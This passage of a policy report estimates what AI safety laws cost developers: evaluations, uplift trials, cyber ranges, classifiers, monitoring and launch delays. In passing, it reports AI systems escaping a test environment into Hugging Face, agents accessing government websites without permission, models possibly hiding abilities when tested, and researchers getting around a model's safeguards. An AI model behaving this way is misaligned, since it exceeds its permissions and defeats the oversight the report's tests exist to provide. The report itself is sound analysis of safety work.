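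SB 53 does not make developers control copies that other people have downloaded. Slater says that open-source developers won changes to recent California bills without defeating the bills' safety goals. But he adds that winning such changes takes technical and legal expertise that many open-source projects lack. For a small project that a law exempts, the cost of following and influencing new bills may therefore matter more than the cost of compliance.

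The other concern is for startups that build products on a large developer's model. Engine argued that SB 1047 would have "rippled through the startup ecosystem" even though it targeted only the largest models, because developers who feared liability would restrict access to them. Andreessen Horowitz said a startup could suddenly lose the model behind its product if the attorney general ordered a shutdown. Both effects are plausible, but an estimate of the developer's own costs would not include them.

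However, they depend on liability and shutdown powers that SB 53 does not contain. Under the current law, a startup is more likely to notice higher prices or later releases. Most compliance costs do not grow with each customer query, so a developer has little direct reason to charge more per query. It might instead release fewer models or keep older ones on sale for longer.

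## What dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming cost in practice

Few companies say what their own tests cost, but outside evaluators have published some prices. A typical attempt by a model to break into a simulated company network cost $168, counting only the use of the model during the attempt. A laboratory trial with 153 volunteers cost $1.9 million for the whole study.

### The stages of a test

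A dangerous-capability evaluation costs money at five stages:

- **Building it.** Specialists write questions, equip a laboratory or construct a computer network for the model to attack.
- **Drawing out the model's best performance**, which evaluators call elicitation. Engineers give the model tools, improve its instructions or train it further on the subject.
- **Running it**, usually many times, because a model may fail at one attempt and succeed at the next.
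- **Judging the results.** A computer can mark multiple-choice answers, but long answers and laboratory samples need people.
- **Repeating it for the next model**, with a harder version once the old one has become too easy.

If *B* is the cost of building a test, *k* is the number of models it can usefully test, and *E*, *R* and *J* are the costs of elicitation, running and judging for each model, then:

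*cost per model = B/k + E + R + J*

A test's cost per model depends on how many models it can be used on before one beats it. A test that costs $400,000 to build adds $50,000 per model if it lasts for eight models, but $400,000 if the first model beats it. Evaluators cannot know in advance how long a test will last.

Elicitation is the easiest stage to skimp on, because a weak effort makes the model look safer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that develops biological tests for AI models, says in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that scores are typically lower bounds on what a model can do, since a motivated user with time and money can probably get more out of it than a standard test does. SecureBio adds that a model may also detect the test and hide its abilities. The EU's Code of Practice requires testers to match the effort of a realistic attacker, so signatories have to pay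 for this stage. If three engineers each cost $400,000 a year, a month of their work on elicitation would cost $100,000 (the staffing and salary figures are invented).

### Biology benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators can give to one model after another. SecureBio estimates that developing one for biology costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Running it on a new model costs a fraction of that, though the cost can still be significant if the model does a lot of computing before each answer.

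METR (2026) gives prices for two well-known benchmarks. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio built to measure how well models troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses, cost an estimated $400,000. It has 322 questions, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, which works out to about $1,240 per question. Experts had to validate the questions, many of which include original photographs or microscope images. LAB-Bench, a benchmark for biology research, cost $2.9 million, well above SecureBio's range.

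A benchmark can quickly become much less useful. Companies could once help rule out a risk by showing that their models did worse than experts. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. High scores like this are harder to interpret, because they don't show whether a beginner using the model could do the work in a laboratory.

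### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift study in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit research organisation, recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had little or no laboratory experience. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each.

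Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. For safety, the tasks used a virus that does not cause disease.

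Only 5.2% of the people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not significant. But the models seemed to help people get further through the individual steps.

METR, one of whose researchers helped to run the trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. It also took a team of four more than a year. METR does not break down the total, but the published attendance gives a sense of what the volunteers cost:

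*153 people × 37 sessions × 4 hours ≈ 22,600 hours*

Active Site paid participants by the hour. At a hypothetical $20 an hour, their pay would come to about $450,000, or roughly a quarter of the budget. The rest had to cover costs such as staff, laboratory space, equipment and materials. The models were a minor expense. The heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments by which companies charge for their models), which would cost $35 for the whole eight weeks at a hypothetical $25 per million.

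Judging took more effort than in an ordinary benchmark. Two couriers collected the samples, and staff tested them in mixed batches so that the assessors could not tell who had used a model. An independent committee decided which participants had attended enough sessions for a separate analysis. People with access to models wrote an average of 23 prompts a day, about 65,000 in total. If an expert spent one minute on each exchange, reading all the chat logs would take almost 1,100 hours and cost about $410,000 at $3,000 a day, the rate The Future Society assumed for outside experts in 2023.

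### Why a conclusive trial would cost more

SecureBio says that an uplift study large enough to detect a real effect reliably costs millions of dollars. The Active Site trial was too small to do that. Its planners expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. On those assumptions, 75 people per group were enough.

The actual success rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Under the planners' statistical standards (a one-sided 5% significance level and 90% power), a trial would need about 350 people per group to detect a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. At $12,400 each, 700 participants would cost $8.7 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because the design, ethics approval and much of the equipment would not cost four or five times as much. But a developer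 that budgets $1.9 million for an uplift study may get an inconclusive result.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, announced that it was funding a large laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. This appears to be the Active Site trial, since both funders supported that trial and the announced design matches it, with beginners working through a multi-step laboratory procedure using either AI or only the internet. The announcement doesn't include a budget.

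Active Site has a newer study, which the research training programme MATS describes on its *Active Site* page as a "new 2026 novice uplift study" with chat logs, weekly notebook entries and surveys. MATS doesn't give the study's size or cost.

### Reusing an expensive study

Uplift studies go out of date too. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. SecureBio expects that researchers might repeat such a study once a year, but not for every model. METR proposes about two a year, with benchmarks for the releases in between. It says most of the costs are fixed, so giving participants one more model is straightforward once a trial is under way.

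METR and SecureBio disagree about how much more laboratory studies cost than benchmarks. SecureBio describes a "cost cliff" between the two. METR considers the Active Site trial comparable in cost to leading benchmarks, especially since models beat most benchmarks within months. SecureBio thinks benchmarks typically last a few model generations and remain useful even after that.

Whether benchmarks cost less than a yearly trial depends on which benchmark is typical. Replacing a $400,000 benchmark every six months would cost $800,000 a year, less than half the price of the trial. At LAB-Bench's price, the same schedule would cost $5.8 million a year, three times as much as the trial. SecureBio sells licences for its evaluations, and METR's post encourages people to fund and join Active Site, so each has some interest in its own side of the comparison.

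Researchers are also trying to learn more from existing data. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's transcripts with colleagues from SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, for example on which DNA fragments to use, and that newer models gave more accurate advice. This suggests that the trial's reassuring result may not hold for models released since. The analysis did not require another eight weeks in a laboratory, but it cannot show whether beginners would follow the better advice successfully.

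Active Site has a more ambitious plan, which is to build a computer simulation of a laboratory study from participants' records. If the simulation's predictions match the results of later trials, developers could run it on each new model for far less than a trial would cost. The simulation is still a research project, and nobody can yet rely on it for a release decision.

### Cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which imitates a company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

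Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost of using the model | $168 | $429 |
| All successful runs at the median cost | about $2,000 | about $4,700 |

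AISI also spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin does not report how much this cost. If six people worked on it full-time at $400,000 a year each (again invented numbers), the staff alone would have cost $1 million, about 150 times as much as all the successful runs together. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer". The range can still be useful for comparing weaker models, since OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but AISI will need something harder for the strongest ones.

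The $168 also excludes the cost of the computers that make up the network. ATT&CK Evaluations, which tests commercial security products against imitations of real hacker groups, rents similar equipment from Amazon. Its *Getting Started* puts the cost of a 2025 setup at about $2,500 a month if it runs continuously. For a 2024 setup, ATT&CK Evaluations estimated $6,000 to $10,000. At the highest rate, 15.4 hours of hosting costs about $210, more than GPT-6.2 Astra's median bill. Zero Energy may be larger or smaller than these networks, but the comparison suggests that hosting could at least double the cost of a run.

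Developers do not always have to build their own range. According to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones, and can host many copies at once. It does not advertise prices. A shared range should cost each customer less, though a developer whose model has already beaten it would have to buy a new one.

### Why testers say cyber tests are getting too expensive

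In July 2026, testers told Axios that bigger cyber benchmarks use so much computing that they are becoming too expensive to build. The article, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, also reports that some testers now get days rather than weeks with a new model. They often share a single connection with a usage limit, so they cannot run large tests before the release.

AISI's low running cost does not refute the complaint, since $168 is the price of one run on one finished range. Evaluators also have to try out a test while they build it, and they need many runs to measure a low success rate. Suppose that a developer wants to show that its model breaks into a network less than 1% of the time. Even if the true rate were 1%, the model would fail 300 times in a row in about 5% of cases:

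*0.99^300 ≈ 0.05*

The developer therefore needs about 300 runs without a success to be 95% confident. At $168 to $429 per run, that costs $50,000 to $129,000 for a single network, and possibly more, because a model that never succeeds may run until the time limit. Proving that a model is dangerous can be much cheaper, because one success may be enough.

AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that reduces this expense by running each test only until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

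Some tests are also expensive because of the material they require. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a benchmark in which models find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws in real software. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, known as zero-days, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would avoid the purchase but mean letting the model probe other people's systems.

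Containing the model during tests also costs money. Shortly before the Axios article appeared, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. AISI has since tightened the security of its own evaluations. Neither OpenAI nor AISI has published what it costs to prevent such escapes, but any developer that tests hacking ability with the safeguards off will have to pay for containment.

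Difficult tests become too easy for new models at different rates. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of cyber tests that Irregular, an outside firm, ran on the model. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 short, well-defined challenges at least once, so that set can measure little further improvement. On tests with real software and hardware, it solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the "elite" ones. These tests probably cost more to build than the short challenges, but they should also stay useful for more models.

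### Long tasks, human comparison groups and expert red-teaming

The Zero Energy results also give a price for long agent tasks, in which a model works alone for hours or days. Both models cost about $10 to $11 per hour of work, so at that rate a 100-hour task would cost about $1,000 per attempt.

Human comparison groups cost far more than running the model. Evaluators often ask experts to attempt the same tasks, because a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the task is for a person. At $3,000 a day, one expert's attempt at a 40-hour task costs $15,000, while a model could work for 40 hours for about $400. Having five experts attempt each of ten such tasks would cost $750,000. As models become able to do longer tasks, human comparisons will cost more even if computing gets cheaper.

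Fixing the number of hours can limit a study's cost. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that gave each participant eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. METR does not give a budget, but 20 participants (an invented number) at $3,000 a day would cost $60,000, about 3% of the price of the Active Site trial. A study like this is cheap because it takes one day and needs no laboratory. It can show whether a new model is more helpful than the last one, but not whether either would help a beginner grow a virus.

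Expert red-teaming has no standard price. SecureBio describes one form in which experts question a model over many turns to find out whether it has rare and dangerous knowledge. The EU Code's benchmark for most evaluations is 20 business days. Three experts working that long would cost $180,000 at $3,000 a day each, or €96,000 at the €200 an hour that Renda and colleagues allowed for outside security services in 2021. Specialists in biological weapons may well charge more than either rate, and some need a secure place to work.

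### Who pays the outside evaluators

Developers pay no fee for much outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation funded the Active Site trial with grants. Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers for help with the design and operations, and the $1.9 million may not include that help. The two funders on the advisory board, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, had no authority over the design.

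The Forum's AI Safety Fund has also supported benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. To the extent that developers finance the Forum, they pay for these tests indirectly and share the cost with their competitors. If five companies split the cost of a trial like Active Site's equally, each would pay $380,000.

Governments pay for another part of the cost of testing. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Taxpayers fund its staff and test networks, so a developer whose model AISI tests gets an evaluation that might otherwise have cost it hundreds of thousands of dollars. A developer's accounts can therefore understate the total cost of testing its models.

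SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions income from grants, evaluation projects for frontier developers, licences that let several of them use its tests, and contracts with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU's AI Office. SecureBio regards licensing as the more durable model. Licensing spreads the cost of building a test over several customers, which means a higher *k* in the formula above.

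Even when testing is free, the developer's staff have to set up access, explain the model and check the results, and the developer gives up computing capacity it could have sold. That capacity may be worth little for a single test, since all 23 successful Zero Energy runs used less than $7,000 worth of the models. Usage limits may therefore reflect scarce computing power or the rush before a launch more than the price of a test.

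Depending on developers for access also makes evaluators less independent. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing periods and limited access to this dependence. The EU's Code strengthens evaluators' position by requiring outside testing of most new flagship models, but signatories still choose their evaluators.

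In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and arranged for outside assessors to work inside their companies. There is no public figure for what these embedded assessors cost in fees or staff time. Suppose a developer hosts five of them, and each takes up a quarter of one employee's time with questions, access requests and checks for confidential information. At $400,000 a year per employee, the staff time would cost $500,000 a year, plus the assessors' own salaries if the developer pays them. The developer also has to trust outsiders with unreleased models and internal plans, which is harder to price.

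Embedded assessors can begin testing earlier than the last few days before a launch. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests. Testing at that stage requires access that a connection shared with other testers cannot provide.

### A year with four model releases

We can use these prices to estimate the yearly cost of a test programme. Suppose a developer releases four models in a year and tests each for biological and cyber risks. To keep up with its models, it commissions one new biology benchmark and builds one new cyber range every year. The staffing levels are invented, and the other amounts come from the prices above.

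| Item | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| New biology benchmark | Price of the Virology Capabilities Test | $400,000 |
| New cyber range | Six people for five months | $1,000,000 |
| Hosting the range | $10,000 a month | $120,000 |
| Elicitation | Three engineers for a month per model | $400,000 |
| Cyber runs | 300 per model at $429 | $515,000 |
| Expert red-teaming | 60 expert-days per model at $3,000 | $720,000 |
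| **Total without an uplift study** | | **$3.2 million** |
| One uplift study | Price of the Active Site trial | $1,900,000 |
| **Total with an uplift study** | | **$5.1 million** |

The programme costs about $0.8 million per release without an uplift study and $1.3 million with one. Almost half of the cost without the study goes to the benchmark and the range, which the developer needs however many models it releases, so a fifth model would add only about $400,000. A developer that licensed existing tests could save much of the $1.4 million for building new ones, but would have to pay licence fees.

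The total understates the cost of fully complying with the EU's Code, which also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation. If tests for those two risks cost as much as the biology and cyber tests, the programme would cost $6.3 million a year, not counting any uplift study. But the developer would run many of these tests even if no law required them, so only part of the amount is an incremental cost.

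The total cost depends most on how often the developer runs an uplift study. Two studies a year, as METR suggests, would bring the total in the table to $7 million, and one for every release would bring it to $10.8 million. A developer that promised in its SB 53 safety framework to run an uplift study before every release would therefore spend about twice as much as one that promised a single study a year. It would also struggle to keep that promise, because the Active Site team needed more than a year to complete one trial.

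## What safeguards, security and launch delays cost

A developer pays for most tests once per model. A filter on inputs and outputs costs money every time somebody uses the model, so its yearly cost grows with the number of customers:

*yearly cost of a filter = computing cost of serving the model × the filter's overhead*

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year (an invented figure) on the computing that answers customers' requests. A filter that adds 1% to that spending costs $1 million a year, and one that adds 20% costs $20 million. If use of the model triples, those costs rise to $3 million and $60 million, but the test programme for four releases still costs $3.2 million.

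### Filters that read every request

In January 2025, Anthropic published detailed measurements of its first "constitutional classifiers", smaller AI models that read the user's request and the main model's answer and stop the exchange if they find dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version designed to block chemical weapons content raised the share of blocked attacks from 14% to 95%. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

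The refusal figure comes from 5,000 real conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. The figure also depends on how much the filter covers. A filter built with the same method to cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well wrongly stopped about 1.74% of traffic. An early prototype designed mainly for robustness refused about 44%.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that needs 3.5% as much computing as the first generation. It uses a "probe", a very small program that reads internal signals the main model already produces. The probe checks all traffic with almost no extra computing and passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier. Testers also found serious weaknesses less often than in the older system.

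If the first generation adds 23.7%, then 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. This is close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a small, cheap model.

Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in the paper, the older system refused 0.073% of requests, which makes the reduction only about a third. The 0.05% includes refusals of harmful requests, so wrongful refusals may be even rarer.

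Google DeepMind's results are similar. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn that checking every interaction using a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost. They let a probe decide the clear cases and used a full model only for the uncertain ones. This cost about one-fiftieth as much as using the full model for everything and was at least as accurate. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini. The study covers only cyber misuse and only users' requests, not the model's answers.

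OpenAI has published a much higher figure for its Safety Reasoner, a model that checks whether content complies with the company's written policies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this kind of checking took up to 16% of total computing in some launches, which adds 19% to the computing used for everything else. That is a peak, because OpenAI often starts with strict policies and heavy checking and adjusts them later. The Safety Reasoner also screens images, videos and conversations about self-harm, so only part of this computing relates to the severe risks that the EU's Code and SB 53 address.

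The lowest figure comes from the developer Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) found that their probe reduced the model's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. However, the 0.6% excludes the additional GPU (the type of chip that runs these models) that the probe ran on. If eight GPUs serve the model (again an invented number), a ninth adds 12.5% to the hardware, unless several copies of the model can share the ninth.

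Applied to the example of $100 million a year, these overheads would cost:

| Safeguard | Published overhead | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifiers (Sharma and colleagues) | 23.7% | $23.7 million |
| Anthropic's later system (Anthropic) | About 1% | About $1 million |
| Safety Reasoner at its peak (OpenAI) | 16% of total computing | About $19 million |
| A comparable model checks everything (Kramár and colleagues) | Up to 100% | Up to $100 million |
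| A probe, then a model for uncertain cases (Kramár and colleagues) | One-fiftieth of the row above | Up to $2 million |
| Reflection AI's probe (Alfano and colleagues) | 0.6% less output, plus one GPU | About $0.6 million, plus the GPU |

The systems cover different subjects and the companies measured them differently, so the table is not a ranking. But it suggests that an estimate based on filters from early 2025 could be more than 20 times too high for a developer that uses probes.

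Developers also have to build and test a filter before they can use it. Anthropic paid outside testers $95,000 to attack its prototype, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. That is only about $20 an hour, because Anthropic paid mainly for results rather than time. At a day rate of $3,000, the same work would have cost about $1.8 million.

Little of this spending began as a response to the two laws. Anthropic developed its first classifiers under its own safety policy, before the EU's duties applied and before California passed SB 53. The Code lists filters as one option among several. The overhead counts as a cost of the rules only if the developer would otherwise have switched the filter off or used a weaker one.

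### Harmless requests that a filter stops

Wrongful refusals cost a developer money through lost customers rather than added computing. At a hypothetical 10 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% affects 5,000 requests and a rate of 0.38% affects 38,000.

The rate can be far higher for a more capable model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added broad classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If they detect one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the share of sessions affected at less than 5%.

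Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, saw the switch on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main benchmark, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Customers who used the model through Anthropic's API got no answer unless they had turned on the fallback.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 0.05%, because one session can contain many requests and the new classifiers covered many more subjects. Anthropic had also set these classifiers to stop requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin.

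Fable 5's safeguards heavily affected customers who work in biology. At launch, the model blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, but that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. An average across all sessions doesn't show this kind of loss. If drug companies bring in 3% of a developer's sales and can't use its best model, the developer may lose much of that 3%, even if few sessions are affected.

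Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5. None of these announcements includes an estimate of lost sales.

### Monitoring and response staff

Filters check one exchange at a time, so developers also look for patterns of misuse across an account's activity. For Fable 5 and similarly capable models, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. This requires storage and controls on who can see the data, and some customers with strict confidentiality rules may choose other providers.

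Staffing figures are scarce. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. It does not give the size of the team. If 30 people moved and each costs $400,000 a year (both figures are hypothetical), their time on safeguards would cost $1 million a month. This would not show up as new spending, because the company already employed them, but it would lose the work they would have done on their old teams.

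Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch the main channels around the clock for reports of safeguard failures. A year has 8,760 hours and one employee works about 1,800, so keeping one person on duty takes about five employees. At $400,000 each, that costs $2 million a year, or $4 million for two people on duty.

False alarms add to the workload if people review them. If a filter flags 5,000 requests a day and each takes five minutes to review, checking them all would take about 417 hours, or 52 people working eight-hour shifts. A more accurate filter can therefore save more in salaries than it costs in computing, although developers can also automate most of the review.

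Neither law requires a round-the-clock team, and a rota of existing staff could meet even the shortest reporting deadlines. After a dispute with the US government over Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic announced its team as part of a voluntary plan to handle safeguard failures.

### Protecting the model's weights

There appears to be no public estimate of what it costs a frontier developer to protect its weights at the level the EU's Code requires, or at the higher level needed to resist government hackers. The cost is probably much higher than the €1 million the Code assumes an attacker could spend, because the developer has to protect every computer and employee with access to the weights, and an attacker has to get through only one of them.

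The cost of securing model weights depends more on how many data centres hold them and how many people need to work with them than on the number of requests, which drives the cost of a filter. Part of the security cost is lost time, because researchers work more slowly if they need approval to use a model or cannot copy it to their own machines.

Developers would pay for much of this protection without any law, because the weights are among their most valuable property. Suppose that a theft would cost a company $2 billion in lost business, and that better security reduces the yearly chance of one from 3% to 1%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The security is then worth $40 million a year to the company:

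*(3% − 1%) × $2 billion = $40 million*

Suppose a well-informed company would spend $40 million a year on security without any legal requirement. A legal standard that costs $30 million a year to meet would add nothing to its costs, while one that costs $55 million would add $15 million. Requiring the higher level can still be justified, because a stolen model could harm people to whom the developer owes nothing.

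The EU's Code is more likely than SB 53 to raise developers' security costs, because it sets a minimum level of security while SB 53 leaves the level to the developer.

Some safeguards protect a company's business as well as the public. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for "distillation", the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic argues that copied models could spread without proper safeguards, but it would have a commercial reason to stop the copying anyway. Distillation is not one of the Code's four main risks, so a compliance estimate should not include the full cost of detecting it.

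### How to price a delay

If testing or safeguards hold up a launch, the developer loses the additional profit that the new model would have earned:

*cost of delay = days of delay × (daily profit with the new model − daily profit without it)*

The following example is purely illustrative. A new model would bring in $10 million a day in additional sales, and serving those customers would cost $6 million. The extra profit is $4 million a day, so a six-week delay costs:

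*42 days × $4 million = $168 million*

A year of testing with an uplift study might cost $5.1 million. Delaying a launch by even two days would cost more, though this comparison depends on several assumptions.

The developer loses the full $168 million only if the delay shortens the model's time on sale, for instance because its successor arrives on a fixed date. If the model still sells for a full year, the developer earns the same $1.46 billion six weeks later. At a 10% yearly cost of capital, that wait costs about $17 million. The developer may lose more if customers move to a competitor in the meantime, but a law that delays all developers equally reduces that risk.

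Testing also causes no delay if it finishes before the rest of the launch preparations. In this example, the Code's benchmark of 20 business days, or about four weeks, adds the full $112 million in delay costs only if the product is otherwise ready to launch when testing starts.

A narrower release usually costs less than a postponed one. If safeguards block the uses that would bring in 5% of the extra profit, the developer loses $200,000 a day instead of the $4 million it would lose by delaying. Over 60 days, that is $12 million rather than $240 million. Anthropic made this kind of choice with Fable 5's biology classifier, saying that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

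### Documented delays and restrictions

Several recent cases show safety concerns holding back a frontier model, but none of the companies blamed a testing law.

| Case | What was unavailable | Duration | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General access | About two months, until Fable 5 | Risk of misuse |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Almost all help with biology | About two months, longer for professional research | Filters not yet precise enough |
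| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All access | 19 days for Fable 5 | US export controls |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The release | Not announced | Concerns of OpenAI's own researchers |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | The start of training | At least six weeks | Safety and security |

Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected companies that defend computer networks or run critical software. These companies paid more than twice the later price of Fable 5, so the restriction cost Anthropic less than a complete delay would have. Anthropic said it restricted access because of the danger of misuse, though the EU's existing requirement that developers keep systemic risks acceptable may also have influenced the decision.

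The June suspension is the only case in which a legal order clearly made a model unavailable. The US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch, following a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut out everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that the ban would also have covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

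At the hypothetical rate of $4 million a day, 19 days would cost $76 million. That would be a cost of export controls, not of the AI Act or SB 53, but it shows that weak safeguards, or even a dispute about whether they are weak, can be expensive for a developer. According to Anthropic, less capable models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in the report. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, which might delay launches unless the testing overlaps with other work.

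OpenAI itself decided to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report. The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI wanted to prevent unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after its AI agents accessed government websites without permission. Political pressure may have played a part, since AI executives were about to meet President Trump, but the report mentions no legal duty to wait.

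In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model until January at the earliest, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the delay as one to the model's release. The difference affects the cost. Starting training later may delay the release, but the developer can use the chips for customers or experiments in the meantime and may make up some of the lost time.

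*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) also describes a new 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones. The wait slows the company's research rather than its sales, so the formula for a delayed launch does not cover it. Anthropic presented both the delay and the wait as voluntary and wants its competitors to slow down too.

The laws may still cause delays that these cases do not show. Companies announce delays to famous models, but they may not mention a launch that slips by a week while lawyers finish a report, or a product that reaches Europe later than America. They may also set stricter standards for themselves because they expect regulators to ask questions.

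### What the published estimates leave out

None of the published compliance estimates includes the computing cost of filters, the sales lost through wrongful refusals or the profit lost through delay. The federal estimate and Rinehart's estimates for the RAISE Act cover only working hours, though Rinehart's could include some hours worked by monitoring staff. The audit prices from Brundage and colleagues cover an outsider's review of a company's safeguards and security, but not the measures themselves.

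The Future Society's estimate also omits the cost of securing model weights and monitoring after release, and it counts only salaries for the 5.33 months of internal testing on its largest model. If testing delayed the launch by that whole period, the lost profit would be about $650 million at $4 million a day, but the delay might be only a few days if the team tested early versions during training.

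To count only the part of these costs that the laws cause, an analyst would need to know how strict a developer's filters would be without those laws, how large its response team would be and how long its testing would last. Developers have not published that information.

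## Compliance costs compared with revenues and training budgets

A test programme that costs $5 million a year can be trivial for one developer and a serious expense for another. Until recently, outsiders had to judge the burden on a developer from estimates of what models such as GPT-4 cost. Since October 2026 they have also had Anthropic's accounts, which the company published before its shares began trading in November.

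### What the developers earn and spend

Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025. It spent $18.8 billion, or 57% of revenue, on computing and infrastructure, and had an operating loss of $1.26 billion. These figures come from *Anthropic*, a company profile by the market research firm Sacra. The profile draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, and on an amendment from early November.

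The net loss was far larger, at $104 billion, but it is a poor measure of what Anthropic can afford. Most of it is an accounting charge, as Nolan (2026) explains for the first half of the year in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the nine months.

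Sacra does not split the computing expense between research and serving customers. This makes compliance costs harder to estimate, because a filter on requests and answers adds only to the cost of serving customers.

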